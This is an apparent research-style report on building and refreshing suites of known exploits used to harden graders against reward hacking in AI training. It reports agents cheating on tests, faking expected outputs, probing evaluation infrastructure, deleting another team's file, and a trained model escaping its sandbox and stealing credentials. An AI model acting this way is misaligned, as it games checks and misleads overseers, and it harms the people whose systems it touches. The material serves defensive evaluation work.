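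One infrastructure change can make many entries obsolete. In its Cybench logs, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and one in which o3 did. A suite might list these as four exploits, but cutting off internet access would stop them all. Once every developer cuts off access, all four entries pass on every grader and no longer help to compare graders. Separate containers had the same effect on a larger scale, blocking most of the known Terminal Bench exploits.

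### Policies that cheat less

Developers who collect exploits from their own logs need policies that cheat, and some of the newest models rarely do. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The reported rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more results from the same test. The last column of the table shows how many runs a developer would need, on average, to record one case of cheating at each rate.

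| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 125 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 91 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1.6 |

These rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, or one case of cheating every 13 to 83 runs. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

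A grader can be exploitable even if a policy rarely cheats. Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash faced the same scenarios, and Flash's high cheating rate shows that there were plenty of shortcuts, which Astra mostly didn't take. Roth and colleagues also planted exploits in their tasks, which are there whether or not a model uses them.

A policy's cheating rate can also change while the grader stays the same. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation infrastructure. A developer who saw only the lower rate might wrongly conclude that the tasks had become more secure.

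Even a low rate of cheating can matter in training. Lyu and colleagues' runs used 256 responses per training step. At that size, a policy that cheats 0.8% of the time would make about two attempts per step.

New exploits can still be found. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it. Developers can also find exploits by telling a well-behaved model to cheat. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but when the October researchers told it to cheat on the original Terminal Bench graders, it succeeded in 69.9% of attempts without hints. The tasks differ, so the size of the gap isn't meaningful, but it does show that a model's ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to what it could exploit.

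### What zero successes can rule out

When *n* independent attacks on a grader all fail, their true success rate is probably below about 3/*n*, the same rule of thumb as for a judge's trials. The exact 95% upper limit is the success rate *p* at which all *n* attacks would fail 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The 3 in the rule of thumb comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

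| Failed attacks | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 49 | 5.9% |
| 133 | 2.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

With only three attempts per task, as in the October experiment, a grader that rewards half of all attacks would reward none of the three one time in eight. The results for a single task are therefore weak evidence, even when the average over many tasks is informative.

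The table's 133 hinted attacks all failed against Zhong and colleagues' final KernelBench grader, but they came from only 15 strategies. If the grader blocks the mechanism behind a strategy, all the attacks based on it will probably fail, so repeated failures from the same strategy add little evidence. In the extreme case, where attacks from the same strategy always succeed or fail together, there are only 15 independent results, and the upper limit is about 18%.

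The truth probably lies in between. Survey statisticians handle this kind of clustering by replacing *n* with an effective sample size:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the average number of attacks per strategy, about 8.9, and ρ measures how strongly results within a strategy agree, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete agreement). If ρ were 0.2, the 133 attacks would count as about 52 independent ones, and the limit would be 5.6%. If ρ were 0.5, they would count as 27, and the limit would be 10.5%. The final grader's results can't be used to estimate ρ because every attack failed. Results from the unrepaired grader, which 62% of the attacks beat, could give a rough value.

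The 2.2% limit applies to further attacks by the same model using the same strategies, while the 18% limit applies to new strategies. The 18% limit holds only if the new strategies resemble the 15 as closely as if all had been drawn at random from one pool. But the published strategies weren't a random sample, and most of them attack the same part of the grader.

Agents that share information aren't independent either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If no agent in such a network cheated, 3/*n* would give an upper limit of about 1.2% on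 the cheating rate, but one accepted cheat could have led many other agents to cheat.

### Estimating the classes nobody has found

When some attacks succeed, a developer can use how often each exploit class recurs to estimate how many classes are still missing. If every class has turned up dozens of times, a new search with the same attacker will probably find few new ones. If many have turned up only once, there are probably others the attacker hasn't found yet.

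Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War, devised a way to estimate the probability of something that has never been observed. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains how testers use it to estimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer has found no vulnerabilities. For exploits, let *n* be the number of successful attacks and *f*₁ the number of classes that appear exactly once among them. The *Good-Turing* estimate of the chance that the next success belongs to an unseen class is

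*f*₁ / *n*

This is because a success picked at random from the collection has an *f*₁/*n* chance of being the only member of its class. If it is, its class would be new to someone who had seen only the other successes.

Ecologists use a related formula, *Chao1*, to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If *f*₂ is the number of classes seen exactly twice, the number of unseen classes is at least about

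*f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose the number of times each class appears follows a Poisson distribution, and class *i* appears λᵢ times on average. The expected numbers of classes seen zero times, once and twice are then

- zero times: Σ e^(−λᵢ)
- once: Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢ)
- twice: Σ (λᵢ²/2) e^(−λᵢ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most twice the product of the first and third. Replacing the second and third sums with the observed counts gives Chao1. The two sides are equal only when all classes are equally common. Exploit classes usually aren't, so the number of missing classes is likely to be higher than the Chao1 estimate.

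Suppose that 200 attacks have succeeded, with 12 exploit classes seen once and six seen twice. Good-Turing estimates a 12/200, or 6%, chance that the next success is of a new class. Chao1 estimates that at least about 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 classes remain unseen. Finding the next new class should take about 17 more successes, or about 170 attacks if only 10% succeed.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology to software testing. An ecologist samples insects from a forest and sorts them into species. A fuzzer samples inputs, and the tester can sort them by the path each one takes through the program and whether it causes a crash. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. The total in the last row is the number of paths found so far plus Chao1's estimate of those still missing.

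| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated total number of paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 |

In an AFL fuzzing run, Good-Turing was a much better guide than the time since the last discovery. Between 12 and 24 hours, the chance of finding a new path fell about ninefold, and the expected wait for the next one rose from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes. Yet the time since the last new path was 18 minutes at 12 hours and only 31 seconds at 24 hours, which might have encouraged a tester to continue.

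The estimates of the total number of paths were less accurate. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate of the total. The estimated total was then 5,408, far below the 12-hour estimate. An exploit collection has hundreds of successes instead of millions of inputs, so its estimates will usually be much rougher.

AFL never crashed the program, but Good-Turing could still put an upper limit on the chance of a crash. The first crashing input would belong to an unseen category, so its probability can't exceed the total probability of all unseen categories. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this use of the estimate. A developer whose attacks all fail could do the same by sorting the failures by approach. A first success by any approach would be a new category. If 400 failed attacks included eight approaches that appeared only once (these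 numbers are also invented), the estimated chance that the next attack earns the reward would therefore be at most about 2%.

All these estimates depend on how finely the developer divides the exploits into classes. If each recording is its own class, *f*₁ equals *n*, and Good-Turing gives a 100% chance that the next success is new. If the developer uses BenchJack's eight broad classes and has seen each one many times, the estimate is zero. Neither result is much use, so classes based on shared weaknesses are a reasonable compromise, although some exploits fit more than one. In the invented example, if a different classification left *f*₁ unchanged but had three classes appearing twice instead of six, the estimated number of missing classes would rise from 12 to 24. A developer should fix the classes before counting and keep them the same when comparing results.

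### A different attacker finds different exploits

These methods all assume that future attacks will come from the same source as past ones. Böhme notes that the claims about AFL hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. Similarly, estimates from an exploit suite hold only for the model that made the attacks, with the same prompt, tools and access to the grader. An exploit that this model would never try adds nothing to *f*₁ or *f*₂, however easy it might be for another model.

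Access to the grader's code can be enough to make attacks succeed. Claude Opus 5 failed in all 159 hinted attacks on the hardened KernelBench graders, which gives a 95% upper limit of 1.9% on its success rate. When it read the code, it succeeded 81.1% of the time. The limit was correct for hinted attacks but didn't apply to attacks informed by the code.

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year. This prediction comes from a model of fuzzing, not an experiment, but it fits the results from the relaxed KernelBench grader that stopped nearly all of Opus's unhinted attacks and let through most of Gemini's. Running Opus for longer would have given a more precise estimate of its own success rate without revealing Gemini's much higher one.

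The estimates also fail when the attacker learns during the search. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new parts of a program and build later inputs from them, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the search continues. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias and propose new estimators that account for it in fuzzing. An engineer who stops when the usual estimate reaches an acceptable risk may stop far too early, and might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that risk.

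Reinforcement learning changes the attacker much more, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' failed training run, where the policy came to give one stock phrase almost every time. An exploit that appeared once in 1,000 attempts before training would have added one to *f*₁, raising the Good-Turing estimate for unseen exploits. Nobody could have predicted from that estimate that the same exploit would make up almost all of the policy's behavior after training.

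## When does passing the suite become a target in itself?

Passing the suite becomes a target once people use the result to decide something. Someone fixing a grader may stop when no exploit in the suite earns a reward, a developer may pick the highest-scoring grader from a group, and a company may require a pass before release or advertise one. In each case, the score can rise without the grader becoming harder to cheat.

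The general principle is Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The more familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

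### Goodhart's law has four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can fail, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. An exploit suite can fail in all four ways.

| Variant | What goes wrong | With an exploit suite |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so the top scorer is partly lucky | The best of many graders does worse on new exploits |
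| Extremal | The relationship breaks down at extreme values | A grader gets a perfect score by rejecting nearly everything |
| Causal | Measure and goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other | Sound graders pass the suite, but making a grader pass doesn't make it sound |
| Adversarial | Somebody games the measure | A team that needs a pass fits its grader to the entries |

The KernelBench grader that blocked every stored attack and every honest solution is a severe case of the extremal variant. Zhong and colleagues describe a milder case from a Terminal Bench task on debugging a logistic regression. The fixer added tests that compared the program's gradients with a reference. These tests stopped attackers from faking the convergence signal, but they also rejected honest solutions that added regularisation, a standard way to keep a statistical model simple.

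The damage from Goodhart's law depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of that gap's distribution is decisive. They call the law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm, which is more likely with a long tail. Exploits probably have a long tail in this sense, because most of the exploits a grader misses may never matter, while a single one can dominate a training run. Two graders that both block 99% of a suite can therefore lead to very different policies.

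### Fitting a repair to the entries

Someone who can see a suite entry while repairing a grader will often block whatever is most visible in it. One SETA task asks the policy to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Zhong and colleagues found three independent exploits: a fake program that prints the expected resolutions, fake software packages, and a dummy process that looks like the display server. Checking that the program is genuine stops only the first. If the suite contains only that exploit, the repaired grader passes even though the other two still work.

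Passing the suite can become the target without anyone intending it. A person in a hurry, or a language model doing the repairs, can satisfy a test by adding a check for one program, which is quick to write. Training on examples can have the same effect. Omni-Judge learned to reject the strings it was trained on but did no better on unfamiliar ones.

### Choosing the luckiest grader

The highest score among many graders can also be inflated, even when nobody has seen the entries. Suppose a developer tests 50 graders on 100 independent entries, and each grader blocks 90% of exploits. Each will score 90 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. The best of the 50 will score about 96 on average, and about a third of the time it will score 97 or more. On 100 new entries, that grader's score should fall back to about 90.

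A larger suite helps. With 1,000 independent entries, the best score would average about 92%. But entries that share a mechanism tend to pass or fail together. If the 100 entries were only as informative as 25 independent ones, at least one of the 50 graders would get a perfect score about 98% of the time.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes's rule can correct for luck. If the graders' true blocking rates vary around a mean *m* with variance τ², and chance adds variance σ² to each score, a grader with score *s* has an expected true rate of about

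*m* + (*s* − *m*) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the graders' true block rates have a standard deviation of 3 points around a mean of 90%, a grader that scores 96% should have a true rate of about 93%. Developers seldom know how much the true rates vary, so it is simpler to retest the top few graders on entries that weren't used to choose them.

### What repeated testing costs

Choosing among 50 finished graders is a fairly mild form of reuse, because nobody used earlier scores to build them. Suppose *n* entries are a random sample of the exploits that matter, and a developer fixes *k* graders before seeing any results. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the chance that any of the *k* scores is wrong by more than ε:

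2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*)

The error therefore grows only with the square root of the logarithm of *k*, the number of graders. With 1,000 entries, a developer can be 95% confident that the scores of 50 graders are all within 6.2 percentage points of their true values. For 5,000 graders, the margin is 7.8 points.

Repairs don't work this way, because each new version of a grader depends on how the last one did. Blum and Hardt demonstrate the effect of this dependence with an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predicted labels for a hidden test set. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined guesses beat chance on the leaderboard but not on other data. The error now grows with √(*k*/*n*), so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles it. A repairer could do something similar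 by making arbitrary changes to a grader and keeping those that raise its total score, without seeing any of the entries.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) produced the same effect with an ordinary procedure. They generated random data with random labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. An analyst picked the 500 variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and a separate test set of 10,000 examples, then combined them. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set.

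They also explain why adaptive questions are so costly. If the answers a repairer has received amount to *b* bits, they can have led to at most 2^*b* different graders, and the bound has to cover all of these. For the final grader it becomes 2^(*b*+1) × exp(−2ε²*n*). With 1,000 entries and 95% confidence, this gives:

| Feedback before the final version | Bits | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
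| None | 0 | 4.3 points |
| 20 overall verdicts of pass or fail | 20 | 9.4 points |
| One report listing the result for every entry | 1,000 | 59 points |

Most repairers will be far from these worst cases. But regression suites usually produce an itemised report, which removes any useful statistical guarantee after a single run.

### Two ways to give less away

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the *reusable holdout*, uses one dataset that the analyst can study freely and another that stays hidden. For a suite, these would be open and hidden entries. An algorithm called Thresholdout compares a grader's results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns only the open result, which the repairer already knows. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the repairer has probably overfitted, and the algorithm returns the hidden result with some noise added.

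Each such disagreement uses up part of a budget *B*, and when the budget runs out the algorithm stops answering. To answer *m* questions to within τ, with a probability β of failure, the hidden set needs a size of the order of

(ln(*m*/β) / τ²) × √(*B* × ln(ln(*m*/β) / τ))

The first factor is what *m* fixed questions would require anyway, so adaptivity multiplies that requirement by roughly the square root of the number of times the repairer overfits. On the random data, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

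Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is simpler. It publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so participants can't build on small lucky gains. With *k* submissions scored on *n* test examples, the error of the best published score is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), and no method can do better than the order of √(log *k*/*n*). In a rerun of a real competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original. The protection weakens if participants use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams that share one suite and compare results would have the same problem.

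Neither guarantee is very useful at the size of most exploit suites. Ignoring constant factors, the Ladder's bound for 50 submissions and 100 entries is about 44 percentage points. Both methods also assume that test cases and future cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Exploit suite entries are not independent, because people collect them from reports and logs and often include several from one strategy. The distribution also changes, because later exploits come from policies that training pushes towards whatever the grader still rewards. Even a perfectly protected suite would measure only how well a grader blocks exploits like those already collected, and the error on new kinds could be any size.

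### The ImageNet retest

In practice, reuse has sometimes done much less harm than the theory allows. Researchers had tested image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for almost a decade, usually with the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 images. Every model did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

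| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Such a drop could come from overfitting to the old images, a difference between the old and new images, or chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point. If overfitting were the main cause, later models should have gained little on the new images, since their designers had spent longer tuning against the old ones. But each point gained on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection that the researchers rebuilt in the same way, each point gained on the old set came with about 1.7 on the new one.

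Recht and colleagues therefore think that the new images were slightly harder. They tested this by selecting images according to the share of paid workers who had agreed that an image showed its label. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points when they matched the original set's level of agreement, but rose by 2.1 when they took only the images with the most agreement. They warn that reuse could have contributed about the same amount to every model's drop in accuracy, which their experiment couldn't detect.

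This is good news for comparing classifiers, but only part of it applies to graders. The classifiers learned from separate training images, and their designers had no practical way to write a rule for one test photograph. Recht and colleagues suggest that this limited choice of models may be why overfitting had so little effect. Someone repairing a grader can usually see the failing entry and write a rule for exactly that entry. A policy in training also changes in response to the grader's mistakes, unlike the new photographs used to test a classifier.

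Stable rankings are also less useful for graders than for classifiers. A classifier that drops from 83% to 72% may still be the best one available. The same may be true of a grader that blocks 85% of new exploits instead of 96%, but training can find and reinforce the 15% it misses.

Passing the suite seems most reassuring when its exploits weren't used to repair the graders and the graders share a design. Both were true of most of the hardened Terminal Bench graders in the October experiment, and ranking them by how they did against known exploits gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how they did against new attacks.

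### Antivirus certification and the WildList

Antivirus testing is a closer precedent because its test cases also come from people who adapt. *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) notes that malware authors may keep adjusting a file until no product detects it.

The researcher Joe Wells started the WildList in the early 1990s as a list of viruses confirmed to be infecting real users' computers. It became the basis of several certificates, the best known of which was VB100, from the trade magazine Virus Bulletin. According to eWeek, a product had to detect everything on the list to earn VB100. Some well-known products failed, including ones from McAfee, Sophos and Trend Micro.

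By 1999 the list had 200 to 300 viruses in active use, out of more than 43,000 known. Bontchev complained in *The WildList* that most products now scored close to 100%, so users couldn't tell from the results which were better. Vendors still printed the award logos on their boxes, and one major vendor announced that it would concentrate on the listed viruses and treat the rest as secondary. Bontchev argued that failing the test showed a product was bad, but passing showed only that it was worth considering. He described a customer with 3,500 workstations infected by a virus that had not been widespread before and that none of the customer's antivirus products detected.

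Marx and Dessmann, of the testing company AV-Test, found that the list had fallen even further behind by 2007. AV-Test was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month, while the WildList had grown by an average of 13 entries a month since 1995. The list covered only programs that spread by themselves, but 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007 was Trojan horses, which don't. A new list usually came out around 40 days or more after the period it covered, and many testers used a three-month-old list to give vendors time to prepare. Marx and Dessmann also pointed out that the list's owner sold certificates based on it, and so had a financial interest in a test that products could easily pass.

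Virus Bulletin defended the certificate by saying that critics had misunderstood it. Hawes (2008), in *A commitment to quality and reliability*, wrote that VB100 measured whether a vendor was competent and reliable, and was never meant to rank products or prove that they caught everything. Vendors already had access to the samples, so "nothing on the list should be new" to them. A single pass meant little without a steady record of passes. This is a reasonable account of what a regression test is for, and an exploit suite can serve the same purpose. But a buyer who saw the VB100 logo on a box was unlikely to interpret it that way.

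The test lab AV-Comparatives showed how quickly a fixed set of samples loses its value. After one September test, it sent vendors the malicious files their products had missed. Its report, *Vendors' reaction to undetected malware samples*, says that 100 days later many products detected every file in the set. Six vendors had added detection for only about 90% of the files they had missed, but their products now scored between 99.2% and 99.9%. Those figures imply that these products had originally detected between about 92% and 99%, so repeating the test would have hidden most of the difference between them.

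The lab also ran *retrospective tests* to measure protection against new threats. It stopped updating the products on a certain date, then tested them on malware that appeared afterwards. Vendors couldn't prepare for these samples, so a product had to recognise them by general features or behaviour. Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009) describes a round that tested 16 products on more than 23,000 samples from a single week. Eight earned the top rank. Such tests take a lot of work. According to AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective proactive test 2012* (2012), the lab froze the products on 1 March and published the results in late July.

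A developer can test a grader in the same way, by keeping an old version and running it against exploits discovered later. Virus Bulletin eventually did both kinds of test. Its *VB100 Methodology* used the full WildList for certification and a separate test to measure how well products kept up with new threats after losing their internet connection.

### Signs that a suite has become a target

The earliest sign that passing the suite has become a target is usually in the repairs. A repair that names a particular string, file or program from a recording has probably blocked that recording and little else. The final KernelBench grader, by contrast, runs the reference program and the submission in separate processes and chooses test inputs that nobody can predict. Both defences would make sense to someone who had never seen the exploits. Some flaws really are confined to one file, but a growing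 share of such narrow repairs is a reason to look more closely.

Testing light variants of the entries is a more direct check. Someone who didn't write the repairs can rename a file, reorder a few steps or reword a message in each exploit, confirm that the variant still works against the unrepaired grader, and then run it against the repaired one. Suppose a grader blocks all 100 entries but lets through five of their 100 variants. If the variants were no harder to block than the originals, all five failures would be variants only about 3% of the time.

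Fresh attacks take more effort, and evaluators should track how the gap between the grader's results on them and on the stored entries changes over time. The attacker, the number of attempts and the tasks have to stay the same, or the gap may widen for other reasons. Running the unrepaired grader against both sets also helps, because the new attacks may be harder or easier to block, just as the new ImageNet images were harder to classify.

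Even a carefully measured gap doesn't prove that anyone fitted the grader to the suite. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, moving the graders into separate containers cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on SETA from 93.1% to 3.0% with hints about known exploits, but only from 69.0% to 46.9% without hints. This gap appeared even though the hardening system had never received the hints. The repairs and the variants can help a developer tell whether a gap comes from overfitting or from a design change like this one, but either way the suite's score no longer shows how well a new attacker would do.

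## How should a suite be refreshed?

Refreshing a suite means finding new exploits, deciding which entries to run, and withholding some entries from the people who repair the grader. In 2026, Xiaomi and Anthropic both published accounts of how they search their training environments for exploits. These accounts cover much of the work of maintaining a suite, though neither describes a formal one.

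### Xiaomi's rounds of cleanup

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training two models, mostly on coding tasks. In early experiments, the policy repeatedly passed coding tasks by finding a published fix. Xiaomi deleted later version history, leftover build files and suspect caches from the environments, and cut off their network access. It then gave a dedicated hack agent examples of exploits from the early experiments and told it to attack the environments. The agent tried the known exploits and searched for new ones.

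The agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in training and that the cleanup had missed. Xiaomi tightened the cleanup and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. Xiaomi repeated this until the agent couldn't exploit any of the environments.

A clean round is evidence only about the agent that ran it, so Xiaomi kept auditing the policy's attempts during training. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, though the audits may have missed some cases. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts, so even a 1% rate would mean about 250 cases per step. Xiaomi set the reward to zero for confirmed cases and used the audit findings to improve the environments further.

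### Anthropic's freeze

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An automated system reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to rule on each flag, and staff could not keep up. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for exploits, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and each flagged environment had to be fixed and pass a rebuilt review before it could return to training.

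Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissal. A developer could measure how often this happens by adding environments with known exploits to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers dismiss. Keeping a record of dismissed flags would also help, because a newer model may get a doubtful exploit to work.

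Anthropic also tested what can happen without these checks by training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real environments that it knew to be exploitable (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. It never made an unauthorised attack before this training. The trained model appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving, so ordinary alignment tests gave little warning.

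All 80 environments in the experiment were exploitable, whereas the April review flagged just over a tenth of the production mix, and not always for exploits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that heavy exposure to exploits is dangerous, but it doesn't show how many exploitable environments a training run can safely contain.

### What to add

Each new entry should be an exploit that somebody has confirmed by running it, stored with several variants because one class of exploit can take many forms. In Xiaomi's examples from coding tasks, to get a published fix, the policy installed a newer release of the software, downloaded a single file, copied the whole project, read the discussion of the bug, or checked which newer versions existed. Cutting off the network stops all five, but a suite with only the first would also pass an environment that blocks software installation and leaves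 the rest of the web open.

Every new model generation should attack the grader before anyone uses it for training or evaluation. Rajan's success rate on the same tests more than doubled with a newer attacker. Anthropic now gives similar advice to outside organisations that run security evaluations of its models. It recommends having the model being tested look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.

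Agents can also report defects. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gave coding agents a tool for reporting broken test infrastructure, along with a policy against cheating. The agents cheated less and detected more defects. Someone still has to check whether a reported defect can earn a reward, but the reports are useful leads, especially when they come from models that rarely cheat.

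Public complaints are a weaker source. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, but nobody has verified the incidents. A developer could get an idea for an attack from most of these reports, but would have to reproduce the attack before adding it to a suite.

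One incident can lead to more than one kind of test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, because an outside evaluator's environment had mistakenly allowed internet access. To test the model's behaviour, Anthropic has since added a misconfigured security puzzle with no permitted solution to the tests it runs before each model release. For an exploit suite, the same incident suggests checking every environment for internet access before use.

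### Why old entries should stay

Old entries in a saturated suite can still catch an exploit that starts working again. *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (De Jong, 2004) gives an example of what deleting such a test can do in competitive coevolution, a search method in which candidate solutions and the tests they face improve against each other.

The same example can be applied to graders. Suppose there are two exploits, A and B, and the current grader blocks A but not B. The test for A looks easier, so the developer deletes it. A new grader then blocks B but not A. Only the test for B is left, so the new grader looks strictly better and replaces the old one. Exploit A works again, and the suite can't detect it.

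But the people repairing the grader will know the old entries well, so developers need two suites. The *open suite* contains every confirmed exploit that the repairers have seen, and developers can't release a grader if any of these exploits earns a reward. The *hidden suite* contains recent exploits that the repairers haven't seen, and its score estimates how well the repairs work on new attacks. Variants of one exploit should stay in the same suite, because a hidden entry that closely resembles an open one is a poor test of how the repairs handle new attacks.

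Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, used a similar split to evolve simulated robots that chase or flee from each other. Each side had 80 robots. Ten from one side evolved against ten opponents, and then the algorithm ranked them by their results against all 80, including the 70 they hadn't trained against. Robots that improved against their ten opponents but got worse against the rest tended to lose their places.

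The robots' opponents kept evolving, so the held-back group was regularly renewed. The entries in a hidden suite don't change, though, and using their results to choose between repairs gradually fits the grader to them. It is safer to report only an overall score, once per release, and then move the entries to the open suite.

### What to leave out of a run

Replaying a stored exploit against a test script takes little compute, but hinted attacks and repeated trials on a language-model judge take much more. If a judge accepts an exploit 5% of the time, 59 trials give a 95% chance of seeing it do so at least once. Running that many trials for each entry in a 500-entry suite requires 29,500 judge calls for every version of the judge.

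Researchers in competitive coevolution have the same problem, because testing each new candidate against every past opponent eventually takes too much computation. They keep past opponents because populations can otherwise cycle, dropping a strategy and rediscovering it once the opposing population can no longer beat it. Rosin and Belew's *hall of fame* (1997), which Casas (2015) describes in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, keeps the best opponent from each generation to test new candidates against.

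Later methods are more selective. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) uses a dominance tournament to track progress, and *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) tests a size-limited archive called MaxSolve\*. *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution* compares the last three archives in the table.

| Archive | What gets in | What gets dropped |
|---|---|---|
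| Hall of fame | The best individual of each generation | Nothing |
| Dominance tournament | A strategy that beats every earlier dominant strategy | Nothing |
| MaxSolve\* | The best individual of each generation | Above 25,000 members, one that never does better than some other member |
| IPCA | A test needed to show that a new solution is worth keeping | No tests |
| LAPCA | A test that separates solutions in the same or neighbouring ranks | Tests no longer needed for this |
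| COSA | One test per underlying skill, plus a few that tell solutions apart | Most other tests |

The dominance tournament is a poor model for an exploit suite. De Jong points out that it can stall when strategies have different strengths, because no newcomer beats all the earlier ones. A suite that admitted entries this way would reject an exploit that works on only a few graders, even if it revealed a weakness that no other entry tests.

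De Jong also objects that most archives choose members for how well they perform rather than how informative they are as tests. An exploit that beats every grader, or that every grader blocks, can't help rank them. Rosin and Belew's *competitive fitness sharing* accounts for this by making each test worth one point, split equally among the candidates that beat it. A grader gets the whole point if it alone blocks an exploit, but only a tenth of a point if nine others block it too. Old, easy entries then contribute little to the comparison, even if there are hundreds.

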